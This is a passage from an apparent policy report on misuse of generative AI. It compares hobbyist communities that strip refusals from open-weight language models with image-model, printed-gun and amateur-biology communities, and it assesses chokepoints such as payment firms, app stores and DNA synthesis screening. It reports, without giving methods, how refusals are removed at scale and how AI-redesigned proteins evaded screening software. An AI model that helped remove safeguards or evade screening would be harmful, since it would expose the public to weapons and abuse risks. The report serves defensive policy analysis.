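Medeiros and colleagues could trace individuals only among the 391 users who posted under a name. Of these, 71 began posting images after taking part in some other way, and 40 of the 71 had interacted with a teacher before they did so. This is consistent with teaching helping to create new producers, but keen newcomers may seek advice and also start making images whether or not the advice helps. The figure would mean more if we knew how many people who never made images had also talked to a teacher.

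Some of this activity grew out of an ordinary hobby. About 30% of models on Civitai carried an anime tag, and many others reproduced characters from games and television, according to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*. Yet the share of images that Civitai labelled as mature or sexual rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. The label also covers revealing clothing and violence, but the increase suggests that a general hobby can change character within two years.

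### The nearest test with language models

Few people would want to look at the output of a model that gives laboratory advice, so the image communities may be a special case. The closest comparison is the trade in what their makers call "uncensored" language models, which have been modified to remove their refusals.

The most detailed count of models with refusals removed is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the research company 10a Labs. It covers Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026 and lists 3,471 original models from at least 1,055 producers. Of these producers, 61% published a single model, while 22 made 31% of the models.

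A largely separate group compresses the models so that they run on ordinary computers. This group published 8,164 copies, an average of 2.4 per original, and three accounts published just over half of them. The copies keep a model available if its maker deletes it. They also make it easier to use, and the number of applications built on altered models has grown with ease of installation more than with the number of models. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its 936 files are still circulating.

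Removing refusals also became easier in late 2025, when a free program automated it. Producers had released about 89 original models a month before then, and they released about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. About half of the program's users published more than one model, compared with less than a third of people who used fine-tuning. The better tool thus attracted more people and kept more of them involved, much as easier adapters seem to have done for images.

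On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications built on altered models. General chatbots made up 37% of them, security tools 16% and document-processing programs another 16%. The researchers separately classed the applications by purpose, labeling 25% explicitly malicious and the rest ambiguous. The malicious class is broad, covering programs for hacking, fraud and writing malware, but also any that produce content by specifically exploiting the lack of safeguards. An AI model did the classifying and nobody checked its accuracy, so the 25% is a rough figure.

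None of the categories the study names concerns biology or chemistry. This is only weak evidence that nobody uses altered models for those purposes, because someone planning an attack would have little reason to publish an application.

Two studies had already counted altered language models. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, started with a small set of known examples and used the links between models and training datasets to infer which other models lacked safeguards. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for telltale words.

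| Study | Total | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | Models inferred to lack safeguards, including compressed copies and models that never had refusals |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | Entries that matched words such as "uncensored" or "roleplay", including compressed copies |
| 10a Labs, all entries | 12,360 | Altered models, compressed copies, merged models and harmful datasets |
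| 10a Labs, originals only | 3,471 | Models whose refusals someone deliberately removed, without the copies |

These totals do not show a trend. Lin and colleagues' total includes one model with more than 19 million downloads whose developer had never trained it to refuse. Sokhansanj's search for "roleplay" probably included some models meant for harmless storytelling. The monthly figures from 10a Labs are better evidence of growth, because the researchers counted every month the same way.

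The studies' findings are more consistent on what people want. Lin and colleagues found 229 GitHub applications, which also mainly offered chat. They identified 52 websites that ran on such models, and one of these, a sexual role-play service, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. Commercial demand can also increase hobbyist activity. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned an altered model from a well-known hobbyist and sold access to it, after which other hobbyists published 73 repackaged versions.

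### What keeps such a community going?

The image communities seem to have grown partly because members enjoy the output, can see at once whether an attempt worked, have plenty of examples to train on and face little legal risk. The table is a rough judgment of how far other fields meet these four conditions.

| | Images | Biology | Chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure in the output | High | Low for pathogens, though some people enjoy the science | High for drugs and fireworks, low for poisons | High for people who like puzzles |
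| Speed of feedback | Seconds | Often weeks in a laboratory, seconds for a computer's score | Usually hours or days | Seconds |
| Examples to learn from | Plentiful | Plentiful for sequences, scarce for hazardous practical work | Plentiful for ordinary chemistry, scarcer for weapons | Plentiful |
| Legal risk | Low for people who only teach or share tools | Severe for weapons | Severe for weapons, high for drugs | Low for practice on one's own systems, high for attacks |

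Medeiros and colleagues found forum users who knew about new laws against sexual deepfakes but did not expect to face consequences. Some had noticed that the US Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes people who publish the images but not people who teach others to make them. But anyone who makes a biological agent for use as a weapon can face life imprisonment in the United States. Police could use a forum for this work to identify suspects, and a member who boasted about a success would be confessing to a serious crime. Members would therefore need to keep their work secret, which would remove most of the status that is a large part of the reward in the image communities.

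Biology on a computer fits the conditions better than biology in a laboratory, and is usually legal. It can also be fun enough that tens of thousands of people have played an online protein-folding game. A community could plausibly form to share adapters for biological design models and compete for high scores. Its members could not tell from a score whether a design worked, but their adapters could help a skilled person with a laboratory.

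The threat of punishment does not always prevent a community from forming. People making illegal drugs at home exchanged advice on online forums in the 1990s, even though they risked years in prison. They wanted the drugs to use or sell. A hobbyist has no comparable use for a nerve agent, and making one could easily kill them. The people who have sought chemical weapons, such as the members of Aum Shinrikyo, wanted to hurt others and worked in secret.

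Cyber meets nearly all the conditions. Breaking into a practice system is legal and gives an immediate result, and hackers were forming communities and competing for reputation well before language models existed. Lin and colleagues studied three underground forums and found experienced users who gave newcomers detailed instructions and scripts for building their own versions of commercial criminal chatbots. This closely resembles the teaching on the image forums, but there is much less evidence for it. The evidence consists of 32 listings, and the researchers did not measure whether the newcomers went on to commit crimes.

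### Printed guns and amateur biology

3D-printed guns show what can happen when hobbyists gather around a dangerous technology. In May 2013, a group in Texas published computer files for a plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. The US State Department made the group take the files down within days, but by then people had downloaded them about 100,000 times, and copies stayed online. Since then, hobbyists in several countries have improved the designs, tested them and written guides for beginners. Some of their guns have reached armed groups, including rebels in Myanmar.

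This history weakens the claim that hobbyists will avoid anything lethal. Some people gave away working weapon designs to strangers for recognition or out of political conviction, even where the guns were illegal. But the conditions were favourable. Many gun owners enjoy shooting, a test firing shows at once whether a design works, and in much of the United States people may legally make guns for their own use. The harm from any one printed gun is also limited, and criminals often have easier ways to get a weapon. Most of what we know comes from police seizures and press reports, which show that the community exists but are a poor guide to how many people it has harmed.

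Amateur biology has developed differently. Since the late 2000s, enthusiasts have set up shared laboratories in many cities, where members learn to edit genes and mostly work with harmless organisms. Enjoying the science and being admired by other members have been enough to sustain the movement for more than 15 years, and no publicly known biological attack has come from it. The databases that Binder describes are consistent with this record.

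The record of amateur biologists is reassuring about what they want, but less so about what they might be willing to do. In 2017 and 2018, a few people publicly injected themselves with home-made gene treatments, so some members will take serious risks for attention. The movement's safety also depends partly on shared laboratories, where people can see what others are doing and ask about it. People who download a model and work at home have nobody around to do this. Would-be bioterrorists are also so rare that a community of thousands would probably contain none, which means that years without an attack are little evidence of what would happen if one joined.

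Printed guns resemble cyber misuse fairly closely, because in both cases enthusiasts can share a nearly finished tool as a file. Amateur biology is the better guide to pathogen misuse, because each person must still do the laboratory work. These histories suggest that open communities are likely to form around hacking tools but unlikely to form around pathogens for their own sake.

### Spillover from harmless demand

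A community could make dangerous misuse easier even if none of its members were interested in weapons. Many people remove refusals because they want sexual role-play, uncensored fiction or a chatbot that doesn't lecture them. But they usually remove the model's general tendency to refuse, which also covered questions about pathogens and malware. Once they publish the modified model, someone with worse intentions can download it and use it without altering it.

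There is good evidence for the first part of this argument. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unmodified ones. The unmodified models complied with an average of 19.2% and the altered ones with 80.0%. Compliance rose for requests about fraud, psychological manipulation, physical harm and social disorder. Hobbyists also work quickly and are not very selective. One producer in the 10a Labs data altered models from 72 families in 79 days. If a developer released an open-weight model with serious biological ability, somebody would probably publish a version without refusals within days or weeks, most likely for reasons unrelated to biology.

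The usual reply is that removing refusals does not add knowledge, so an altered model that knows little virology will answer readily but badly. Sokhansanj's test measured whether models complied, not whether their answers would have helped anyone. Hobbyists also favour small models because they run on home computers. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and models of that size generally know much less than the leading ones. Skilled attackers gain least, since they could remove the refusals themselves.

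Both sides are largely right, and the disagreement depends on how capable the underlying model is. The earlier example of 49 novices and a microbiologist with a 5% chance of success helps show why. Suppose, as another invented assumption, that refusals halve each novice's chance and don't change the microbiologist's.

| Novice's chance without refusals | Chance of at least one success with refusals | Chance of at least one success once hobbyists remove them |
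|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5.2% | 5.5% |
| 1% | 25.7% | 41.9% |

As long as models give novices little help, the hobbyists' work hardly changes the risk. If a model could raise a novice's chance of success to 1%, the same work would add about 16 percentage points to the risk. The danger of spillover therefore grows as more capable open-weight models are released, even if the community's size and motives stay the same. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data would reduce the danger, because hobbyists who want unrestricted chat have no reason to put that knowledge back.

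Scientists might release models with dangerous capabilities for good reasons. A team that studies vaccines could retrain a genome model on the viruses its developers had excluded, then publish the new weights so that others could check the results. The retraining would restore an ability, which most alterations to chatbots don't do, and the team would have the expertise to choose good data and test the model properly. The researchers who retrained Evo 2 and the protein models wanted to measure how well safeguards worked, but they took much the same technical steps. In biology, legitimate research that ends in an open release may be a more likely source of spillover than hobbyists.

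In cyber misuse, hobbyists have already gone beyond removing refusals. Of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found, 257 were security tools and nine were dedicated malware generators. Many of the security tools may have honest uses, since companies pay people to test their defences. But the developers had connected the altered models to other software and given them an interface, so other users could start with a working tool.

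## Do payment and app-store controls have an equivalent in biology?

Hobbyists often give their models away, but businesses that turn those models into products depend on other companies. A nudification service that charges customers needs a payment processor, and a phone app usually needs a place in Apple's or Google's store. Someone trying to build a virus may similarly need to buy synthetic DNA. Payment processing, app stores and synthetic DNA are possible chokepoints because many misusers need them and few parties supply them.

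A chokepoint is more likely to work if misusers need what it supplies, the suppliers are few enough for a government or a campaign to reach them all, those suppliers can recognise misuse, and there are few substitutes. A chokepoint can meet some of these conditions and still be useless. Every nudification website needs electricity, for example, and few companies supply it, but a power company can't see what its customers do with their computers.

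### Payment companies

Payment companies had their clearest success at Civitai, which banned models of real people in May 2025. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that the platform had already made several other changes under pressure from payment processors and 404 Media's coverage. Civitai also cited new AI rules in the United States and Europe. Payment pressure was one of several causes, and we can't tell whether it would have been enough alone.

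Payment processors had leverage over Civitai because it was a business with investors and with many customers who had no interest in nudification. A processor that withdrew would have cut off the income from all those customers. The threat gave Civitai a reason to search its own models, so the processors didn't have to examine any.

This leverage disappears where nobody is making money. The people who made celebrity models for Civitai earned almost nothing from them, and many of the deleted models soon reappeared elsewhere. Payment controls can do more against the commercial sites. An operator can look for a less careful processor or accept cryptocurrency, but it would probably lose customers because of the inconvenience.

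Other suppliers can have the same effect. MrDeepFakes, then the best-known website for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025. Its operators announced that a service provider had withdrawn permanently and that they had lost too much data to continue. They didn't name the provider or give its reasons, so a technical failure may have mattered as much as any objection to the content. The 2026 study *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* found that posts and requests increased on other forums afterwards. Congress had passed the Take It Down Act about a week before the closure, so the two effects are hard to separate, but neither seems to have reduced overall activity.

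### App stores

Apple and Google control the app stores that most phone users outside China use. Both review apps before listing them and had rules against sexual content well before 2026. The Tech Transparency Project, a non-profit research group, tested how well those rules worked.

In January, the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could show a clothed woman naked or in minimal clothing. Of these, 38 were in both stores, so there were 64 different apps. AppMagic, a company that estimates app sales, estimated their combined downloads at 705 million and revenue at $117 million.

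For *Dangerous by Design*, published in April, the Tech Transparency Project searched each store for seven terms from new accounts and tested the first ten results for each, using AI-generated photographs of women who don't exist. Eighteen of the 46 apps from Apple's store and 20 of the 49 from Google's could undress the woman in the photograph. AppMagic estimated that the apps in this investigation had been downloaded 483 million times and had made $122 million in revenue.

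The download figures are a poor measure of how many people made abusive images. Many of the apps offer face swaps, video effects or virtual clothes fitting, and most people who installed them may have wanted only those features. The fall from 705 million to 483 million is not evidence of a trend, because the researchers compiled the two lists differently.

The April investigation also found that the stores were promoting some of these apps. An advertisement for one was the top result in three of the Apple searches, and Apple's suggested search terms led to nine more. The researchers think commission may explain the lax enforcement, since the stores take up to 30% of in-app purchases. But weak review and an advertising system that rewards relevance seem at least as likely to be the cause, because 30% of $122 million is only about $37 million over the apps' lifetime, a tiny sum for Apple or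 Google.

Apple and Google removed apps when somebody gave them a list. By the Tech Transparency Project's count, Apple removed 27 apps and Google removed 31 after the January report, followed by 15 and seven, respectively, after the April report. Three apps that had produced nude images in January no longer did so in later tests, though they still put women in bikinis. One developer said he hadn't known that Grok, the hosted model behind his app, would make such pictures, and that he had since tightened its settings. The company that supplies a hosted model is therefore another possible chokepoint, but not for apps that run an open-weight model instead.

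In October 2026, Apple changed its App Store rules to explicitly prohibit apps that let users make sexually explicit images of real people without consent, according to Cybernews' *Apple tightens App Store rules to keep AI nudification apps out*. The rules also prohibit apps that conceal a feature during review and reveal it after approval. Apple already banned pornographic apps, so the new wording will help only if Apple checks apps more often.

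On 2 December, the day the EU's ban on nudification systems took effect, the European Commission sent formal requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. The Commission asked whether they had assessed the risks and how they stopped users, including children, from downloading illegal apps (The Brussels Times, 2026). The Commission included Meta because of its advertising. The Tech Transparency Project reported in July that thousands of advertisements for nudification apps carried the name of GatherOne, one of Meta's main advertising partners in China.

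Even if both stores removed every such app, the websites would remain, and many of their customers already visit them directly without using an app store or search engine. Stricter stores would mostly stop people who come across the tools by chance, including teenagers, but that could still prevent a lot of abuse.

### What DNA suppliers check

Biologists routinely order DNA from specialist companies. The customer sends a genetic sequence as a text file, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* explains that this matters for biological weapons because the sequences of many viruses are public, and scientists can build a working virus from synthetic DNA without a natural sample.

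ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes screening as two checks. The supplier compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks whether the customer is legitimate. It then fills, delays or refuses the order. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* describes American health department guidance that also asks customers to verify the recipient and keep a record when they pass sensitive DNA to someone else.

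The definition of a dangerous sequence has changed. Under the 2024 American rules, a supplier looked for sequences that matched a regulated pathogen or toxin better than anything else, and ignored those that also occurred in unregulated organisms. Rutgers told its researchers that from 13 October 2026 the definition would include any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, whatever organism it came from. The new definition is harder to apply, because a supplier must know what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the promised guidance.

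DNA suppliers can see much more than payment companies because the order contains the exact sequence, but they still struggle to tell who means harm. A vaccine researcher may order the same sequence as an attacker, and Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that typical screening produces many false alarms, which are expensive for people to review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one order in a million is malicious, and that the software always flags it but also flags 1% of harmless orders. Staff would have to review about 10,000 orders to find the malicious one. App reviewers have a much easier job because they can upload a test photograph and look at the result.

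### What the law requires

The United States issued its first guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010, as voluntary best practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the next major step, when the White House made screening a condition of federal funding for life science research. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking the White House whether a replacement existed.

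By June 2026, support for compulsory screening had become unusually broad. An open letter of 3 June, published in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), was signed by life scientists, national security experts and former White House officials. ChinaTalk reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also supported it. AI companies have an obvious reason to support this policy, because DNA suppliers would bear most of the cost. But major American suppliers also want a law covering the whole market, since those that screen now compete with companies that save money by not screening.

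The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its requirements. Anyone with federal life science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA) with software verified by NIST, the government's standards agency. They must also verify customers' identities, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years.

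The new policy is stricter than the old one, which let suppliers choose their screening tools and largely vouch for themselves. NIST will now test both the software and the suppliers. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. New machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST checks.

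The policy's main limitation is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. It says officials should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but a supplier with only private customers does not have to comply. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and a future president could change it.

Biosecurity experts gave the new US rules on synthetic DNA qualified praise, 王 (2026) reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, drawing on coverage in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary practice to verification but doubted that NIST would have enough money. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said the rules would make DNA harder to misuse, though some key terms were vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules for benchtop machines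 don't cover those that laboratories already own. Manufacturers are encouraged, but not required, to buy these machines back.

Congress could extend the requirement to every supplier. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January 2026 that would direct the Commerce Department to do so, according to The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House has its own bill, and NTI wants Congress to merge the two and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027.

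The European Union has no common screening requirement in force. When the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025, it said that member states had differing screening rules or none. Screening is a small part of that proposal, which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) presents mainly as a plan to make European biotechnology more competitive. Health ministers first debated the proposal on 16 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*.

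The UK government asks suppliers to screen sequences and customers, in guidance published in October 2024, but does not require them to. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules may lead foreign suppliers to screen anyway, because they will want to keep selling to American laboratories. That incentive would be stronger if the rules covered all American buyers.

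### Where DNA screening falls short

Screening software has mostly looked for resemblance to known dangerous sequences, so it can miss a dangerous sequence that looks unfamiliar. In October 2025, a Microsoft-led team reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign proteins of concern so that some versions got past suppliers' screening software. The team tested this only on computers and did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that screening companies wrote and distributed fixes before the paper appeared. The updated software still missed a few designs.

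This was a good outcome, because researchers found the weakness before anyone is known to have exploited it. It also suggests that newer design tools will expose other weaknesses, so someone has to keep testing and updating the software.

A second difficulty is that software that examines each piece of DNA separately can miss the significance of the whole order. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have built a tool that assesses all the pieces together. In their test data it caught every disguised order without flagging a harmless one, according to Tin Tức's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp*. But the researchers designed it to recognise known toxins, and a perfect score on their own data doesn't show how it would perform on millions of real orders. It also can't see what a customer has bought from another company. Only shared reporting could fill that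 gap, and the new American policy moves towards it by sending flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI.

Some suppliers don't screen at all, and about 34% of the world's suppliers are in China, beyond the reach of American funding rules, according to ChinaTalk. By 2030, Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity grant-maker, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad et al., 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

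Suppose the world reached exactly those targets and a malicious buyer picked a supplier at random. If 90% of the suppliers that screen would catch the order, the chance of catching it would be 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If refusals had no consequences for the buyer, the chance of catching three attempts in a row would be about 37%. But if the first refusal led to a police visit, the buyer might never try again. Reporting therefore matters almost as much as the screening software. The calculation also assumes that buyers don't know which suppliers are lax, which is why Monrad and colleagues want policies to keep them uncertain.

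### Controls on pathogens and chemicals

A would-be attacker could also look for a living culture. In the United States, laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, and their staff must pass a background check. The government therefore knows who the legal holders are, and there are only a few hundred of them. Export controls cover a similar set of pathogens and toxins.

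Carus describes two cases that show why checking customers matters and how it can fail. In 1995, Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria from a commercial collection under false pretences. The supplier grew suspicious when he kept asking about delivery, and the police recovered the samples. Congress tightened the rules on such transfers the next year. The Rajneeshees bought their salmonella through a medical laboratory that the cult ran, so a check on whether the customer was a genuine laboratory would probably have approved the order.

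Authorities see much less of what happens outside registered laboratories. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* says American border officers lack standard procedures for identifying suspect biological material, and that unlicensed laboratories have operated until someone found them by accident. Even the US Defense Department mistakenly sent live anthrax to other laboratories for years.

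Chemical weapons are made from other chemicals, called precursors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires member states to declare and restrict listed chemicals. Many precursors are also used in everyday products such as pesticides and plastics, so many companies sell them and a single purchase rarely looks suspicious. Aum Shinrikyo bought chemicals through front companies before the convention took effect. EESC (2026), a committee that advises the EU institutions, recommends controlling sensitive biological products as Europe controls the ingredients of illegal drugs, by licensing the people who may receive them.

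Drug precursor controls also offer a warning. American restrictions on methamphetamine ingredients in the 1990s cut the drug's supply sharply, but producers found other sources within a year or two. They had a large market to serve and had the money to find them.

### The chokepoints compared

| Chokepoint | Does the misuser need it? | Do few parties control it? | Can they recognise misuse? | What are the substitutes? |
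|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment companies | Commercial operators do, but hobbyists don't | Fairly few | Only by looking at what a merchant sells | Free tools and other ways to pay |
| App stores | No | Yes, two companies | Yes, by testing each app | Websites, chat bots and models run at home |
| DNA suppliers | For some pathogens | No, and many are outside American and European control | Partly, from the sequence and the customer | Suppliers that don't screen, older benchtop machines and natural samples |
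| Registered pathogen laboratories | For some pathogens | Fairly few in each country | Partly, through staff vetting and transfer records | Natural sources and synthetic DNA |
| Chemical suppliers | For most chemical weapons | No | Poorly, because most purchases are ordinary | Other ingredients and other sellers |

No row does well on every question. App stores are the most concentrated and have the clearest view of misuse, but users need them least. DNA suppliers are nearly the opposite, since users need them more, but they are less concentrated and see misuse less clearly.

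### Convenience and necessary inputs

These results partly support a common argument that controls in biology can stop determined people, while controls on nudification only make it less convenient. On this view, a person who wants an abusive image badly enough can still make one, but a biological project can't go ahead without what the controls withhold.

The half about nudification is well supported. Payment companies and app stores never hold the model, and anyone with a suitable computer can run it without them. The controls still aren't weak, because most customers have no technical skill and came for the convenience.

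Whether DNA screening could serve as an equivalent control depends on the agent. The recent biological attacks in Binder's data all involved toxins, and some toxins, such as ricin, come from common plants, so DNA screening would have been irrelevant to many of those cases. Somebody who wants a pathogen that still circulates might find it in nature or, like the suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, already work with it. Gronvall also points out that scientists can modify existing DNA in many ways without ordering a new sequence.

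Synthetic DNA comes closest to being necessary for pathogens that are almost impossible to get any other way. Only two laboratories officially hold smallpox, for example, so an outsider would have few other routes to it. The same is true of a virus that exists only as a computer design. These agents are among those that could kill the most people, so screening DNA orders is more valuable than the historical cases suggest. Screening also applies to trained microbiologists, who gain little from a chatbot's basic advice but may still have to order DNA if they can't get a culture.

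The small number of would-be attackers also makes DNA sales easier to control. When a nudification site closes, its customers are still willing to pay, so another operator has a reason to serve them. Too few terrorists want dangerous DNA to support a business selling it to them. Suppliers that don't screen mostly skip it to save money, and they would lose very little by turning such customers away. A law that covered every supplier might therefore stay effective longer than the restrictions on methamphetamine ingredients did.

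Released AI models can weaken these controls by redesigning sequences that screening software would otherwise recognise, and by helping a less skilled person modify an organism that is easy to obtain. Suppliers can't do much about the second problem, but they can respond to the first by updating their software, even after a model's weights are public. Whether they do so quickly enough will depend partly on money, and NIST's duties under the new American policy are subject to available funding.

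## Is cybercrime the closest parallel?

Cybercriminals have been buying and selling tools and services for about two decades, while too few terrorists want dangerous DNA to support a market in it. The cybercrime market has many of the same parts as the nudification economy. Police and payment companies have also intervened in it often enough for researchers to measure the results, but no comparable measurements exist for nudification.

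### Crime as a rented service

Cybercrime-as-a-service is the sale or rental of criminal tools and services to customers who could not build them. One of the simplest examples is DDoS-for-hire. A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or internet connection with unwanted traffic until it stops working. The customer chooses a target on the service's website, and the service carries out the attack.

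Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, report that subscriptions start at a few dollars a month. Customers include teenagers who disrupt online exams at school and gamers who knock their opponents offline, and many of them wrongly believe this is legal. Many operators were customers first, much as some members of the image forums later made images themselves.

One such service, vDOS, earned more than $597,000 in two years and launched 915,000 attacks, according to Brunt, Pandey and McCoy's *Booted*, which used the service's leaked records. That is about 65 cents an attack.

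More serious crimes involve more people. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until they pay. Typically a developer writes it, an affiliate breaks into a company and installs it, and the two share the ransom. The affiliate may buy a stolen password from someone else to get in. In June 2026, Europol and national police forces acted against three platforms that rented out malicious software, freezing money and servers and recovering 27 million stolen logins (Fadilpašić, 2026, *27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered*).

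| Role in cybercrime | Closest match in nudification | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the criminal tool | Developers and modifiers of image models | Companies that train image models mostly have lawful customers in mind |
| Seller who rents out the tool | Operator of a nudification site | Little, since both sell convenience to people without skills |
| Affiliate who carries out the attack | None | A ransomware affiliate needs some skill |
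| Seller of stolen passwords | None | A nudification customer needs only a photograph |
| Web host | Web host | Some criminal hosts advertise that they ignore complaints |
| Payment service | Payment service | Cybercriminals rely more on cryptocurrency |
| Unskilled customer | Unskilled customer | Most cybercriminals want money, while nudification customers want the image |

DDoS-for-hire is the cybercrime most like nudification, because its customers are often young, unskilled and motivated by spite or amusement. Ransomware and fraud are less similar because they are usually done for money, and a fraudster who stops making money will probably do something else. Someone who wants to humiliate a former partner doesn't expect to make money from it, so reducing the profits of nudification discourages the people who run the sites but does little to change what their customers want.

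Some ransomware gangs have dozens of members, can replace seized servers and live in countries that won't extradite them. Nudification operators also work across borders, so the two groups differ partly in degree.

Victims of cybercrime and nudification differ more in how well they can protect themselves. A company can install updates, keep backups and pay a specialist firm to filter out hostile traffic, but the person in a photograph can do almost nothing to stop a stranger from altering it.

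### Cutting off the money

The best-known evidence on payments comes from a 2011 study of spam. Researchers ordered medicines, imitation watches and pirated software from sellers who advertised by junk email, then traced which banks took the money. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the goods, weighted by how much spam advertised them.

Banks were also the hardest part of the business to replace. A seller could buy a new web address for less than a dollar and choose among thousands of web hosts, but opening a new account to take card payments took days or weeks. The 95% figure shows that a few banks mattered a great deal, but not what would happen if they stopped serving these customers.

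Some of the same researchers published a partial answer the next year, after brand owners had begun complaining to the card networks about particular sellers. The researchers kept placing orders and recorded which bank handled the next one after a seller's payment account stopped working. It was the same bank 11% of the time if there had been a complaint and 36% of the time if there had not.

Complaints did the most damage to sellers of pirated software. For six of the 16 accounts that had drawn complaints, the researchers could not buy from the seller again, compared with eight of the 44 accounts without complaints. The numbers are small, but members of criminal forums also announced that all the pirated software programmes had closed.

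Sellers of medicines had a larger and more profitable business, and most found another bank. Some began asking new customers for identity documents to keep out undercover buyers. This also drove away real customers. One person who earned commission from such a site complained that only about 10% of his orders went through.

A similar campaign in 2014 targeted DDoS-for-hire services. Researchers monitored 23 services that took PayPal and reported their accounts to the company, which began suspending the accounts. Within weeks, the share of services that could accept PayPal on a given day fell from 70–80% to 10–30%. Seven services closed, and most of the others added alternatives such as Bitcoin. The researchers had no comparison group, so some of the seven might have closed anyway, and data collection stopped after about six weeks.

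Such a campaign can sharply reduce a large business's revenue. Monthly revenue at vDOS peaked at more than $42,000 in the month before PayPal acted and had fallen to just over $20,000 by its last full month, according to Krebs on Security (2017). Pandey, Brunt and McCoy found in *Undermining Cybercrime* that customers who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin.

This is encouraging for payment controls on nudification, whose customers also pay small amounts for something easy. It is less relevant to serious cybercrime today, because ransomware gangs demand cryptocurrency from the start, and a victim whose business has stopped working has a much stronger reason to learn to use it than a teenager who wants to win a game.

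### What police action achieved

Researchers at or linked to the University of Cambridge have measured the effects of police action against DDoS-for-hire services for years. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues modelled how the number of attacks changed after different interventions. Arrests reduced attacks for about two weeks, and prison sentences had no widespread effect, according to a summary by Glasgow City of Science and Innovation. Seizing the services' infrastructure, as the FBI did in December 2018, had a far more noticeable effect.

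Kopp, Santanna and colleagues studied the same FBI operation in *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), using five months of traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. They also found a reduction, but it was temporary, and one of the services soon returned at a new web address.

In December 2022, the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest services, about half of those then operating. Vu and colleagues, several of whom had helped the police choose the targets, measured the results with four sets of attack data. More than half of the seized sites returned, typically within a day, but their new addresses drew 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones. Even so, attacks worldwide fell by only 20% to 40% and recovered within about six weeks. A second round of seizures in May 2023 had no clear effect.

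| Action | Size of the effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests | Fewer attacks | About two weeks |
| Prison sentences | No widespread effect | Not applicable |
| UK search adverts, December 2017 to June 2018 | Attacks on UK targets stopped growing while attacks elsewhere kept rising | About six months |
| Seizure of 15 addresses, December 2018 | Noticeably fewer attacks | A few weeks |
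| Seizure of 49 addresses, December 2022 | 20% to 40% fewer attacks worldwide | At most about six weeks |
| Seizure of 13 addresses, May 2023 | No clear effect | Not applicable |

The figures for December 2022 are probably upper limits on the seizures' effect. Attacks often decline around Christmas, and two of the four datasets show a significant drop in December 2021, when no seizures took place.

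A cut of 20% to 40% for six weeks equals about 2% to 5% of a year's attacks. To sustain that cut all year, the police would have to repeat the operation eight or nine times with the same result each time, which the disappointing second round makes doubtful.

The market recovered even though most of the seized services lost their customers. Vu and colleagues explain that the two largest services, which claimed more than half of all attacks, survived both rounds, while new small ones replaced those that closed. *Taking Down Booters*, a post by the researchers on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, adds that attacks rose above their earlier level in some datasets. The same could happen with nudification, where a single site received more than a fifth of the monthly visitors counted by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. Closing fifty minor sites but not that one might achieve little.

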